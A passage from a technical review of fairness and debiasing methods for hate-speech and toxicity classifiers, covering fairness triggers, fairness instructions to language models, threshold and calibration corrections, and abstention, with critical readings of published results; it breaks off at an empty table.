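The bound weights both groups equally, while overall accuracy gives more weight to the larger group. This is why the most accurate version misses the most attacks on the smaller group.

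The bound does not prove that debiasing must make a real classifier worse. The original classifier in the example already exceeds the minimum, with error rates of 17% and 6.5% that add up to 23.5%. If demographic parity holds only approximately, the minimum falls by the remaining gap in flag rates.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi cite this trade-off to explain why erasing gender makes professions harder to predict. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's tests, FaRM lowered profession accuracy from 80.0% to 55.6%, compared with the loss of 2 points on DIAL. But Simai and colleagues kept accuracy at about 74% while hiding gender about as well as FaRM did. Most of FaRM's loss on the biographies therefore came from the method, not from an unavoidable conflict between gender and profession.

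### When the group is part of the offence

The conflict is much harder to avoid for hate speech in the narrow sense, because the targeted group is part of what defines the offence. Erasing whether a comment mentions a protected group removes evidence the classifier needs, as masking identity words does.

Suppose the 60 toxic identity comments in the example are hate speech and the 80 toxic background comments are ordinary insults. For a hate speech classifier, the base rates are then 30% and 0%, and the two error rates must add up to at least 0.30. Every flagged background comment is a false alarm, and the background set is four times as large as the identity set. Under demographic parity, the most accurate classifier therefore flags nothing. It is 94% accurate but misses all 60 hate speech comments.

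Schäfer and colleagues used an adversary to erase only which group a comment mentions, which keeps the evidence that there is a target. The lower bound on error then depends on how much the share of toxic comments differs between groups. In Civil Comments, 28% of comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, compared with 13.7% of those that mention women. If a classifier flagged both sets of comments at the same rate, its error rates on the two sets would add up to at least 14 percentage points.

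The case for erasing dialect is better because dialect is not part of what makes a comment hateful. Some of the error included in the bound may also be only disagreement with wrong labels.

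## Changing only the input: fairness triggers and instructions to language models

A platform that rents its classifier from another company can change only the text it sends, because it cannot retrain the classifier or transform its representations. It can compute a short sequence that makes the classifier's predictions fairer and attach it to every comment. With a large language model, the platform can instead write an instruction in ordinary English.

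### From reprogramming to a fairness trigger

Model reprogramming gives a trained network a new task by changing its input, not its weights. In one demonstration, researchers added a computed pattern of pixels to pictures, and a network trained to recognize objects then counted the squares in them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Reprogramming*, used the technique to make an existing classifier fairer at its original task. They call the sequence they add to the input a fairness trigger.

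BERT looks up each word in a table of vectors, called embeddings, before its first layer processes the text. The trigger consists of extra embeddings, five by default, placed after the last word of every comment. At each position i the embedding is

δᵢ = E vᵢ

where E is BERT's embedding table and vᵢ is a list of weights, one per vocabulary entry, that add up to 1. In the soft version the weights can take any values, so a position can hold a blend of many words. In the hard version one entry gets all the weight, so the trigger is a sequence of real words or word pieces. A service that accepts only text can use a hard trigger but not a soft one.

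The method alters only the embeddings that enter BERT's first layer, although the word "reprogramming" suggests a deeper change. The hidden layers keep the same weights and compute different vectors only because their input is different.

Training chooses the trigger δ to minimize

L_util + λ L_fair

L_util is the usual cross-entropy on the toxicity labels. L_fair is high when an adversary, trained at the same time, can predict the group from the classifier's output. As in the work of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, the adversary receives both the output and the true label if the goal is equalized odds, but only the output if the goal is demographic parity.

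### Why the same five words could help every comment

A trigger adds the same words to every comment, so it gives the classifier no new information about any of them, but Zhang and colleagues explain that it can hide information already there. Suppose a classifier flags comments about Muslims more readily than comments about Christians, and the words of one comment favour Muslims over Christians as its subject by 50 to 1. The trigger adds five words, each seven times as common in comments about Christians as in comments about Muslims. If the evidence from separate words multiplies, the five words favour Christians by 7⁵ = 16,807 to 1, and the whole text favours them by 336 to 1. If a comment's own words had favoured Christians by 50 to 1, the whole text would favour them by about 840,000 to 1. In both cases the estimated probability of "Christian" is above 99%, so the classifier treats the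 two comments alike.

Their theorem turns this into a limit. As the probability of group z given the trigger approaches 1,

MI(Ŷ; Z | Y) → 0

MI is mutual information, here the amount that the prediction Ŷ reveals about the group Z among comments with the same label Y. When it is zero, the classifier satisfies equalized odds. The proof needs these assumptions:

1. Words that depend on the label and words that depend on the group form separate vocabularies.
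2. Given the label or the group, words occur independently of one another, so order and context do not matter.
3. The classifier uses a text only through two estimates: the probability of toxicity based on the label words, and the probability of each group based on the group words. Small changes in these estimates cause only small changes in the output.
4. Words that point very strongly away from the trigger's group are rare.
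5. The classifier has never trained on texts that contain the trigger.

### Do the assumptions hold for abuse?

Hate speech rarely has separate vocabularies for toxicity and for group identity. A slur for gay men indicates both toxicity and the group, and so do several of the proxies for "gay" that D-BIAS masks. The trigger does not block group information carried by label words. The first assumption also implies that harmless comments use the same label words whichever group they mention. If harmless comments about Muslims mention terrorism more often, a classifier that reacts to "terrorism" will still score them as more toxic.

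The multiplication in the example relies on the second assumption, but BERT interprets words in context, so it could treat five stray words at the end of a comment as noise instead of as evidence about the subject. The example also assumes that a comment is about either Muslims or Christians. Real comments often mention both, in which case evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

The fifth assumption matters if a platform later retrains the classifier. If the training texts have the trigger attached, the classifier can learn to ignore the trigger.

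Zhang and colleagues tested their explanation on comments that mention religion. They trained a separate classifier to recognize which religion a text mentions, then gave it three hard triggers with no comment attached. They also added each trigger to the harmless comment "muslims need to take a look in the mirror".

| Trigger | Toxicity score of the comment | Trigger alone: Christian | Trigger alone: Muslim | Trigger alone: other religion |
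|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.149 | – | – | – |
| same diocesan bula rev proceedings | 0.069 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| soto cc rib hebrew armenian | 0.054 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| paul long course parish body | 0.073 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Training found religious words, as the theory predicts, but the trigger least clearly associated with a single religion lowered the score the most. The test on an empty text also does not show whether "diocesan" overrides "muslims" when both are present. The score of 0.149 was already far below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the trigger did not change the decision. A trigger that lowered every score, regardless of the group, would perform just as well on this one comment.

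### Results on Civil Comments

Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on 223,858 comments from Civil Comments and then froze its weights. They trained the triggers on a separate tuning set of 45,180 comments and tested on 133,782. The groups came from four attributes: gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. They measured fairness with two scores, both ideally zero. The equalized odds score averages the false positive and false negative equality differences. The demographic parity score adds up how far the share of comments flagged in each group is from the overall share.

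The table gives one setting for each method. Adversarial training from scratch used the full training set, while adversarial fine-tuning started from the finished classifier and used only the tuning set. The output correction is the one Hardt and colleagues proposed along with equalized odds. The top row follows from the share of comments that are toxic, which is 11.3%.

| Method | Accuracy | Equalized odds score | Accuracy | Demographic parity score |
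|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging nothing | 88.7% | 0 | 88.7% | 0 |
| Original classifier | 92.3% | 0.054 | 92.2% | 0.036 |
| Adversarial training from scratch | 91.9% | 0.023 | 90.5% | 0.018 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 92.5% | 0.041 | 90.9% | 0.007 |
| Output correction | 91.5% | 0.031 | 91.3% | 0.032 |
| Soft trigger | 91.7% | 0.011 | 91.3% | 0.009 |
| Hard trigger | 90.1% | 0.014 | 90.6% | 0.007 |

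For equalized odds, the soft trigger removed four fifths of the disparity and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, a better result than any alternative. The hard trigger, the only kind that can be typed into a text box, lowered accuracy by 2.2 points.

The original classifier is only 3.6 points more accurate than one that flags nothing. The soft trigger loses a sixth of that advantage, and the hard trigger loses about three fifths. At their strongest settings, both adversarial methods reached a disparity of 0.000 with 88.8% accuracy, almost certainly because they flagged next to nothing.

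The triggers' success may also come partly from the classifier flagging fewer comments. The demographic parity score shrinks whenever a classifier flags fewer comments in every group, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how much abuse the classifier missed. Even with λ set to zero, so that nothing in the loss rewarded fairness, the soft trigger halved the demographic parity score, from 0.036 to 0.018. Model selection may also have contributed, because Zhang and colleagues chose among versions of each debiased model by the disparity on validation data, but chose the original classifier by accuracy.

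Demographic parity also makes a classifier miss more abuse of heavily attacked groups. Of the comments that mention homosexuality, 28% are toxic, so a classifier that flagged 11% of the comments about each group would miss at least three fifths of the toxic ones about homosexuality.

The results are averages over three runs, and it is hard to tell which differences are larger than chance would produce. Some of the published standard deviations are impossible. For one method, a score that cannot be negative has a mean of 0.000 and a standard deviation of 0.033.

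### Small tuning sets and other models

A trigger has few adjustable parameters, so it should need little data. With 1% of the tuning set, about 450 comments, the soft trigger reduced the equalized odds score from 0.054 to 0.033 with 91.8% accuracy. Adversarial fine-tuning, which changes all of BERT's weights, raised the score to 0.060 on the same comments. With only a few hundred labelled examples, it can therefore fail to make errors more equal across groups, or make them slightly less equal.

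When trained on about 45 comments, the soft trigger had a demographic parity score of 0.009, a quarter of the original. A trigger can hardly learn much about four attributes from so few comments, which again suggests that part of the drop comes from flagging fewer comments overall.

Longer triggers made the classifier fairer but less accurate. A single soft word lowered the equalized odds score only from 0.054 to 0.051, while five words lowered it to 0.011 and twenty to 0.004. When the goal was demographic parity, twenty words lowered accuracy to 89.0%, close to the accuracy of a classifier that flags nothing.

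Zhang and colleagues suggest that a customer without access to a classifier's weights could train a trigger on a substitute model and use it on the real one. On Civil Comments, a trigger trained on one BERT classifier worked about as well on another, but the two differed only in the random seed used for training. A commercial service is likely to differ much more from any substitute. The harder tests used photographs of faces. A trigger transferred to a different network and task still improved fairness but lowered accuracy more. Accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers could only query the model and had to estimate gradients from its outputs.

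### Telling a language model to be fair

An instruction to a language model is also a fixed sequence added to every input without changing the model. But a person writes it, so it doesn't require gradients or group labels.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, note that Perspective is deprecated and that platforms are turning to language models, which receive the moderation policy as part of the prompt. Using language models makes some measurements harder. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 alongside conventional classifiers but could report only precision and recall for it, because the model returned a class and not a score. Calculating BPSN AUC and checking calibration both require scores.

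Wang and colleagues tested instructions on three small language models: Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 billion and 8 billion. The basic prompt defined toxicity and asked whether a comment contained any, with "Yes" or "No" as the answer. They compared it with three alternatives:

- Few-shot prompting adds one toxic and one harmless example for each group.
- Fairness imagination asks the model to imagine a world without bias regarding race, gender or religion.
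- Fairness instruction asks it not to "rely on stereotypes or biases" regarding that attribute.

The comments came from Civil Comments and from a dataset that the company Jigsaw released for a competition. Both datasets come from the same commenting platform, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be. Each comment mentioned Black or white people, women or men, or Christians, Muslims or Jews. The researchers excluded comments that used an insult to name a group.

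They measured fairness in two ways. Individual unfairness is the average change in the probability of the model's verdict when the group mentioned in a comment is swapped for another, similar to the counterfactual token fairness gap. Group disparity adds up how far each group's error rate is from the average across groups.

The fairness instruction reduced individual unfairness and raised accuracy in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and attribute. The other prompts were less consistent. Few-shot examples reduced individual unfairness for Llama but increased it in every case for both Qwen models. Fairness imagination helped with religion but increased individual unfairness for race and gender in Llama and the smaller Qwen model.

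Even with the fairness instruction, group disparities changed less consistently. The disparity in false positives narrowed in 15 of the 18 cases, but the disparity in missed abuse widened in 11. The table shows the results for religion before and after adding the instruction. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Individual unfairness | FPR disparity | FNR disparity |
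|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Llama 3.2, 3B | 71.3% → 78.1% | 3.8 → 1.7 | 36.8 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 4.2 |
| | Qwen3, 4B | 77.5% → 80.5% | 3.3 → 1.7 | 21.1 → 4.7 | 5.2 → 5.1 |
| | Qwen3, 8B | 66.3% → 73.9% | 4.7 → 3.2 | 42.1 → 28.6 | 3.0 → 7.5 |
| Jigsaw | Llama 3.2, 3B | 65.2% → 87.2% | 4.3 → 1.9 | 31.9 → 4.0 | 8.3 → 36.4 |
| | Qwen3, 4B | 77.3% → 89.3% | 3.7 → 1.6 | 17.4 → 3.1 | 5.9 → 26.7 |
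| | Qwen3, 8B | 56.5% → 67.5% | 5.5 → 3.6 | 18.6 → 14.2 | 6.3 → 2.1 |

The most likely explanation is that the models flagged far too many harmless comments at first and the instruction made them flag fewer comments overall. That would raise accuracy, because most comments are harmless, and narrow the gap in false alarms. The models would also miss more abuse, with a larger effect for some religions than others. The two large increases on Jigsaw are uncertain, because the test seems to include only 200 comments per religion. If a tenth of those are toxic, one missed comment changes a religion's FNR by 5 points.

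For encoder models such as BERT and RoBERTa, Wang and colleagues compared six standard debiasing methods. Training on swapped copies was the most reliable, reducing individual unfairness for every model, dataset and attribute. This is partly because the method trains a classifier to give swapped comments the same label, and the metric measures whether it does. Here too, lower individual unfairness did not always come with smaller group disparities. For BERT on comments about race in Civil Comments, swapped copies reduced individual unfairness from 3.2 to 0.5, but raised the FPR disparity from 0.5 to 5.9 points and the FNR disparity from 10.0 to 18.5 points, and lowered accuracy from 78.4% to 76.8%.

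### Finding the verdicts that need checking

An instruction applies to every comment, including those that the model already classifies fairly. A platform might prefer to find the biased verdicts and review only those. Wang and colleagues mainly tested whether explanations of a model's output can help find them. They used 16 variants of methods, such as occlusion, that estimate how much each word contributed to a verdict. If an identity word contributed a lot, the verdict may change when the comment names a different group instead.

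This worked well with the better methods. The researchers ranked the smaller Qwen model's verdicts on 4,000 comments about race by how much identity words mattered according to the gradient. Swapping the group changed the probability of the verdict by an average of 5.0 points in the top half and 0.1 points in the bottom half.

Asking Qwen whether stereotypes had influenced its previous answer was much less useful. It answered yes for only 86 of the 4,000 verdicts, and those were less sensitive to a swap than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, flagged 399 of Qwen's verdicts as biased. A swap changed these by an average of 4.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the others, so the flags were somewhat useful but missed most of the sensitive cases.

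Explanations did not help to choose the fairest of several models. Measuring unfairness directly on a few hundred validation comments worked better and usually took less computation. Explanations did help in training, where they were used to penalize the contribution of identity words, much as Kennedy and colleagues did. In BERT, one such penalty reduced the FNR disparity for race from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. Training with a penalty based on an explanation can make that explanation less informative afterwards. Attention weights became much worse at revealing the remaining bias, but occlusion still worked.

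### FairToT

*When to Invoke* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes FairToT, a system that decides for each sentence whether to ask a language model for a second assessment. It handles implicit hate speech, which conveys hostility without slurs or open threats. FairToT first replaces the group mentioned in the sentence with a placeholder, and the model estimates the probability p₀ that the result is hateful. It then replaces the placeholder with each of several groups e in turn and gets a probability pₑ for each. The difference σₑ = pₑ − p₀ measures how much mentioning group e changes the model's estimate.

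FairToT combines two measures of inconsistency. The variance V of σₑ across the groups shows how unevenly the model treats them in this sentence. The second measure, θ, takes the variance of σₑ across many sentences for each group, then averages over the groups. The risk is

R = ½ · min(V, 0.25) / 0.25 + ½ · θ

If R is at least 0.35, a second prompt instructs the model to check that the versions differ only in the group, judge the message without regard to the group, and assign new probabilities that differ by at most 0.02.

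In one example from Ren and colleagues, the score changed from 0.88 to 0.72 for Black people, from 0.69 to 0.71 for white people, and from 0.82 to 0.73 for immigrants. On three datasets, with GPT-3.5-Turbo and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average variance within a sentence fell from between 0.01 and 0.12 to about 0.00007 in most cases.

That last figure comes from the prompt, which includes an instruction to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 to the scores in a repeating pattern so that they are not all identical. With four groups, the offsets are −0.01, 0, +0.01 and −0.01, and their variance is 0.000069, the same value as in the paper's worked case study. The experiment therefore shows that the models followed an instruction to write nearly equal numbers.

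Ren and colleagues did not measure accuracy and tested only on hateful sentences, so their results do not show whether the scores were correct. A model that gave every sentence a score of 0.02 would do just as well on their metrics while missing all the abuse. In the case study, "come together white people or perish" scored 0.05, while versions that named Black people, Jews or Muslims scored between 0.87 and 0.95. The dataset treats the original as hateful, so the fair correction is to raise the low score, but equal scores of 0.05 would count as the same success. The swapped versions may also differ in meaning, because the original echoes a white nationalist appeal.

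The rule for when to intervene also gives different results depending on how θ is calculated. In the example with scores of 0.88, 0.69 and 0.82, V is 0.0063, which contributes 0.013 to R. The averages reported for θ before the correction are at most 0.24, which adds at most 0.12. The total is far below the threshold of 0.35, so by the published formula FairToT would not intervene. In the case study, however, the researchers calculate θ differently and get 0.86. Half of that is 0.43, which exceeds the threshold regardless of the sentence, so all five sentences in the case study qualify. FairToT also needs a probability for the placeholder and for every group before it can decide whether to intervene, so with four groups it must assess each sentence five times.

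### Definitions in the prompt

Moderation prompts usually contain a definition of hate speech. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested whether a more precise definition would reduce unequal treatment, using the four models they had already compared on identically worded HateCheck sentences. They added HateCheck's definition, which names sex and gender identity among the protected characteristics.

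With the definition, the extra misses of hateful statements about women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek Flash. Neither change was statistically significant. The explanations that the models had to give for each verdict suggest why the definition had so little effect. Without it, Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" not hateful, describing it as personal dislike of one individual. It described the same sentence about trans people as hostility towards a group. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates in which Hy4 missed a statement about women, and it mostly persisted with the definition. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its verdict, but a moderator who reads these explanations will see different standards applied to the two groups.

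The definition did make a difference for immigrants, because it covers national and ethnic origin but not immigration status. With the definition in its prompt, Hy4 missed 13 hateful statements about immigrants that it had caught before, and its explanations cited the fact that the definition does not list them. Its extra misses for that group rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. A platform that adds a list of protected groups to its prompt should therefore test what happens to groups that are not on the list.

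Reclaimed slurs are harder to define. Chance and Chang used the 300 posts from IYKYK, in which members of the affected communities had judged whether a slur was reclaimed. They tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose models, all released before 2026, and ran six of the eight with and without definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. With the definitions, GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and two of the moderation systems had higher F1 scores for recognizing reclaimed use, but Llama 3 and WildChat had lower ones. The slur was reclaimed in about 59% of the posts, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would be about 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service, both with the definitions, were more accurate. Agreement with the annotators was worst for the n-word, at or below chance for nearly every system.

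ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, takes a written policy and returns the probability that a text violates it. When Chance and Chang added a sentence saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang attribute the gain in F1 to this general fall in probabilities, not to the model distinguishing better between the two uses. The 0.07 difference may reflect some ability to tell them apart, but the added sentence also makes ShieldGemma more likely to miss real abuse.

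The models' explanations changed more than their classifications. When the prompt included the definitions, words such as "identity" and "camaraderie" became frequent in the explanations, and "reclamatory" was among the most common words even in explanations of why a post was derogatory. A platform that judged its prompt by how well the explanations matched its policy would overestimate the improvement in classification.

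### Fine-tuning for moderation

If instructions are not enough, a developer can fine-tune a language model on moderation examples. Chance and Chang expected this to make models worse at judging context, and compared each moderation system with a general-purpose model from the same family. The results were mixed. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, Llama Guard 3 did about as well as Llama 3, and GPT-4o did slightly better than OpenAI's moderation service. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Its developers had trained it to judge requests to chatbots, which may be why it did so badly on social media posts.

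Fine-tuning can also make it impossible to correct a model through its input. Chance and Chang could not test the definitions on WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 because those models' outputs did not vary with the prompt. ShieldGemma, by contrast, takes its policy as text, so a platform can change the policy without retraining. None of these comparisons used AAE text without slurs, so they do not show whether instructions or fine-tuning reduce dialect bias.

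## Correcting the outputs: thresholds, calibration, abstention and ensembles

A platform can also change how it uses the model's score, without changing the model or its input. This needs no access to the model's weights and usually takes little computing. However, a rule that uses only the score must treat two comments with the same score alike, even if one is harmless and the other is abusive. Most corrections therefore need information beyond the score.

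| Correction | Needed to set it up | Needed for each comment |
|---|---|---|
| Group-specific thresholds | Labelled comments from every group | Score and group |
| Temperature scaling | Labelled comments | Score |
| Recalibration by group | Labelled comments from every group | Score and all groups mentioned |
| Abstention | A limit on how many comments people can review | Score, and a reviewer if the score is uncertain |
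| Dialect routing | Labelled text in the dialect | Text and a dialect detector |
| Ensemble of classifiers | Labelled comments, with copies that name other groups | Scores from several classifiers |

### Group-specific thresholds

Hardt and colleagues proposed group-specific thresholds to satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds. To choose the thresholds, developers need a labelled sample that shows how scores, labels and groups are related. They can then apply the thresholds using only the score and group of each new comment.

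Equalizing a single error rate takes one fixed threshold per group. Equalized odds is harder because FPR and recall must both match, and there may be no pair of fixed thresholds that achieves this. Hardt and colleagues solve this by choosing at random between two thresholds. In the example of 1,000 comments, this could give both sets an FPR of about 14% and a recall of about 82%. The platform would flag every identity comment above the higher threshold and a random 59% of those between it and the original threshold. Among background comments, it would keep the existing flags and add a random 9% of the comments the classifier had passed. Accuracy would fall by about six percentage points, and two people who post the same words might get different verdicts.

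Under equalized odds, the classifier can be no more accurate for any group than for the group it handles worst. Hardt and colleagues regard this as a useful incentive, because the company bears the loss and can reduce it by improving the classifier for that group. They calculated that a lender using credit scores would keep 92.8% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. They recommend correcting thresholds only when better data are no longer an option.

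A comment can mention several groups at once. Eight identities give 256 possible combinations, most of them too rare to set a separate threshold for each. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows that, for a variety of fairness criteria, the best rule needs only one adjustable number per group, even when groups overlap.

Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, tested output correction on more than a dozen language models trained to detect toxicity. They compared comments that mention religion, race or gender with comments that do not, and measured disparity as the larger of the gaps in recall and false positive rate. They used the method of Hardt and colleagues and also the Fair Score Transformer, which adjusts the scores until the two sets of comments have average scores within a chosen limit of each other, both for toxic comments and for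 harmless ones. Developers can change this limit to trade fairness against accuracy, whereas the method of Hardt and colleagues gives a single result.

On the Jigsaw competition data, the transformer reduced BERT's disparity from 0.18 to 0.08 for religion and from 0.10 to 0.05 for gender. The disparity fell only from 0.10 to 0.09 for race and stayed at 0.15 for comments about LGBT people. In the case Baldini and colleagues highlight, the disparity for religion halved and accuracy fell by only 2%. Results were worse on HateXplain, a much smaller dataset. The method of Hardt and colleagues still reduced the disparity substantially, but it lowered some models' balanced accuracy by more than six percentage points. The transformer's gains on the development data sometimes disappeared on the test data.

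Chance differences between training runs can change disparity as much as these corrections do. When Baldini and colleagues retrained one large model on HateXplain and changed only the random seed, the disparity for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30, while balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80.

In experiments on tasks other than hate speech detection, *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) found that output correction usually achieved greater fairness than methods applied during training, though those methods can reach higher accuracy. The corrected decisions were also fairer when the original scores were calibrated.

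### Temperature scaling and recalibration by group

Temperature scaling recalibrates scores with a single number T. It divides the log-odds z of each score by T and converts the result back into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each score by a constant, T. A score of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.2. If T is 2, this becomes 1.1, which is a score of 0.75. A score of 0.1 becomes 0.25, and 0.5 stays the same. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled comments held back from training.

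Temperature scaling works without identifying groups, but it can't make decisions fairer. It keeps the scores in the same order, so every AUC stays the same, and it moves no comment across a threshold of 0.5. It also can't raise or lower all scores together. After weighting by inverse group size, a background comment with a true toxicity probability of 0.10 may score 0.5, and it will still score 0.5 at any temperature.

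Temperature scaling only rescales the log-odds, Platt scaling also adds a constant, and isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) compared these methods on confidence scores from language models. For the confidence that Gemma 2 stated in words, the expected calibration error was 0.400 before correction, 0.154 after temperature scaling, 0.025 after isotonic regression and 0.004 after Platt scaling. Temperature scaling was often the weakest method, though it was slightly the best for the confidence that Qwen2.5-7B stated in words.

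All of these methods depend on the held-out comments. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) warns that the data must be fresh and representative, that a small sample gives only a weak guarantee, and that scores may need recalibrating when the incoming data change.

A single calibration curve cannot fix scores that are too high for one group and correct for another. Multicalibration, introduced in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), requires scores to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) achieves this with many small decision trees. Each tree adds a correction based on the score and group membership. For example, one tree might subtract 0.1 from scores above 0.3 if the comment mentions Muslims. Together,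 the trees minimize the squared difference between score and label, and a comment that mentions two groups receives the corrections for both.

They tested the method on several datasets, including Civil Comments with its eight identity groups, for which they used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Overall, it matched or outperformed earlier multicalibration methods. But their error measure weights each group by its share of the data, so a group mentioned in 1% of comments can add at most 0.01, even if all its scores are wrong. As the impossibility results imply, a score calibrated for every group will usually still give the groups different error rates.

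### Abstention

With abstention, the classifier labels only the comments it scores confidently, and people review the rest. Coverage is the share of comments the classifier labels. Confidence is usually the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability that a comment is hateful, so scores of 0.95 and 0.05 are equally confident. Abstention does not require the platform to identify groups, but it works well for everyone only if the classifier's errors have low confidence in every group.

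Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, analysed what happens when they do not. They give each prediction a margin, which is its confidence if it is correct and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Here confidence is half the log-odds of the predicted class, so a score of 0.5 has a margin of zero. If the classifier abstains below a confidence of τ, its accuracy on the remaining comments is

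A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

where F(τ) is the share of comments with a margin of at most τ. Suppose the margins in each of two groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In a group with a mean margin of 1, accuracy is 84% without abstention and 96% with τ = 1. In a group with a mean of −0.25, accuracy falls from 40% to 32%, because the classifier is more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Jones and colleagues prove that this holds for a broad family of symmetric distributions: abstention helps a group that starts above 50% accuracy and harms one that starts below.

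Abstaining can raise a group's accuracy and still leave it further behind other groups. On a dataset of sentence pairs, abstaining on half the examples raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group but from 77% to 95% in the next worst. For BERT on Civil Comments, average accuracy rose as the classifier abstained more, while accuracy in the worst group sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. For models trained with Group DRO, abstaining consistently improved worst-group accuracy on all five datasets that Jones and colleagues tested, including Civil Comments.

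Abstention also assumes that the reviewers judge better than the classifier. This is doubtful for harmless tweets in AAE, because annotators were more likely to call a tweet offensive when they did not know its dialect. Reviewers who make the same mistake would confirm the false alarm.

### How training affects later corrections

Surana tested thresholds, temperature scaling and abstention on three versions of DistilBERT. One had standard training, one used weights inversely proportional to group size and capped at 50, and one used Group DRO. Each version was trained on 160,000 comments from Civil Comments. The test set had 20,000 comments, of which 18,217 mentioned no identity. In the table, the calibration gap is the subgroup's expected calibration error (ECE) minus the background's.

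| Identity | Test comments | BPSN AUC, standard | BPSN AUC, reweighted | BPSN AUC, Group DRO | Calibration gap, standard | Calibration gap, reweighted | Calibration gap, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 276 | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 | +0.077 | +0.232 | +0.017 |
| Black | 146 | 0.764 | 0.822 | 0.839 | +0.085 | +0.230 | +0.027 |
| Muslim | 247 | 0.823 | 0.910 | 0.894 | +0.061 | +0.092 | −0.014 |
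| Christian | 474 | 0.912 | 0.972 | 0.938 | +0.032 | +0.049 | −0.008 |
| Jewish | 83 | 0.850 | 0.928 | 0.883 | +0.134 | +0.160 | +0.011 |
| Female | 566 | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.892 | +0.029 | +0.069 | +0.007 |
| Male | 506 | 0.865 | 0.925 | 0.885 | +0.033 | +0.085 | +0.010 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.896 | +0.087 | +0.153 | −0.004 |

Reweighting and Group DRO both raised BPSN AUC, which reflects false alarms, for all eight identities. But both lowered BNSP AUC, which reflects missed abuse, for all four identities with enough toxic comments to measure it. The drop was 0.10 to 0.12 with reweighting and 0.03 to 0.09 with Group DRO. AUC within each subgroup hardly changed, so neither method made the classifier better at telling toxic from harmless comments about the same group.

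Reweighting also widened every calibration gap, to as much as +0.232 for comments that mention white people. Group DRO removed the gaps by making the scores about equally unreliable for every group, raising the background's ECE from 0.010 to 0.118. Overall ECE was 0.013 with standard training, 0.042 with reweighting and 0.134 with Group DRO. The Group DRO figure is hard to reconcile with the group figures, because the background makes up 91% of the test set and no listed subgroup has an ECE above 0.145, so the overall ECE should be at most about 0.12.

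Some of the gaps under standard training may be due to small samples. If five comments each have a score of 0.5 and the classifier is perfectly calibrated, the share that turns out toxic will still differ from 0.5 by an average of 0.19. ECE includes such chance differences, which are larger when each bin contains few comments. Surana used 15 bins, and the largest gap under standard training, +0.134, belongs to the smallest subgroup, with 83 comments. The smallest gap, +0.029, belongs to the largest subgroup. Resampling the test set, as Surana did to obtain confidence intervals, does not remove this bias. The gaps of +0.23 after reweighting are too large to be mainly due to chance.

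Both fairness methods also produced more high-confidence errors. The share of harmless comments about white people that scored above 0.9 was 0.5% with standard training, 10.4% with reweighting and 9.3% with Group DRO. "His skin is white like the Clintons" scored 0.91 with standard training and 0.99 with either fairness method. No harmless comment about white, Muslim or gay people scored above 0.99 with standard training, but 1.5% to 4.3% did with the fairness methods. The percentages are consistent with only 183 harmless comments about white people, so 10.4% would be 19 comments, and the shares above 0.99 would be two to seven comments per group. Reweighting may cause these extreme scores because large weights on a few examples encourage a network to memorize them.

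**Thresholds.** For the standard classifier, Surana chose a threshold for each identity to bring its error rate as close as possible to the background's. The gap for comments about white people barely moved, from 19.9 to 19.7 percentage points, and the gap for Muslims widened from 9.3 to 11.2. The classifier's low AUC within the white subgroup, 0.763, explains this better than the cause Surana gives, confident errors that no threshold can separate from real abuse, because the classifier made very few of those. When toxic and harmless comments have such similar scores, moving the threshold mostly exchanges false alarms for missed abuse, so total errors barely change. The result therefore does not contradict Baldini and colleagues, who corrected FPR and recall instead of total error.

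Temperature scaling left every score unchanged because the best temperature was 1.0 for all three classifiers. The classifier from standard training was already well calibrated overall, and the reweighted classifier's errors were concentrated in certain subgroups, which a single temperature cannot correct. Group DRO's calibration error was about the same in every group, so one Platt or isotonic curve might have corrected much of it, but Surana did not test either.

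**Abstention.** With standard training, abstention greatly reduced errors overall, but not for every group. The last four columns give the difference between a subgroup's error rate and the background's, in percentage points.

| Coverage | Overall error rate | White | Muslim | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
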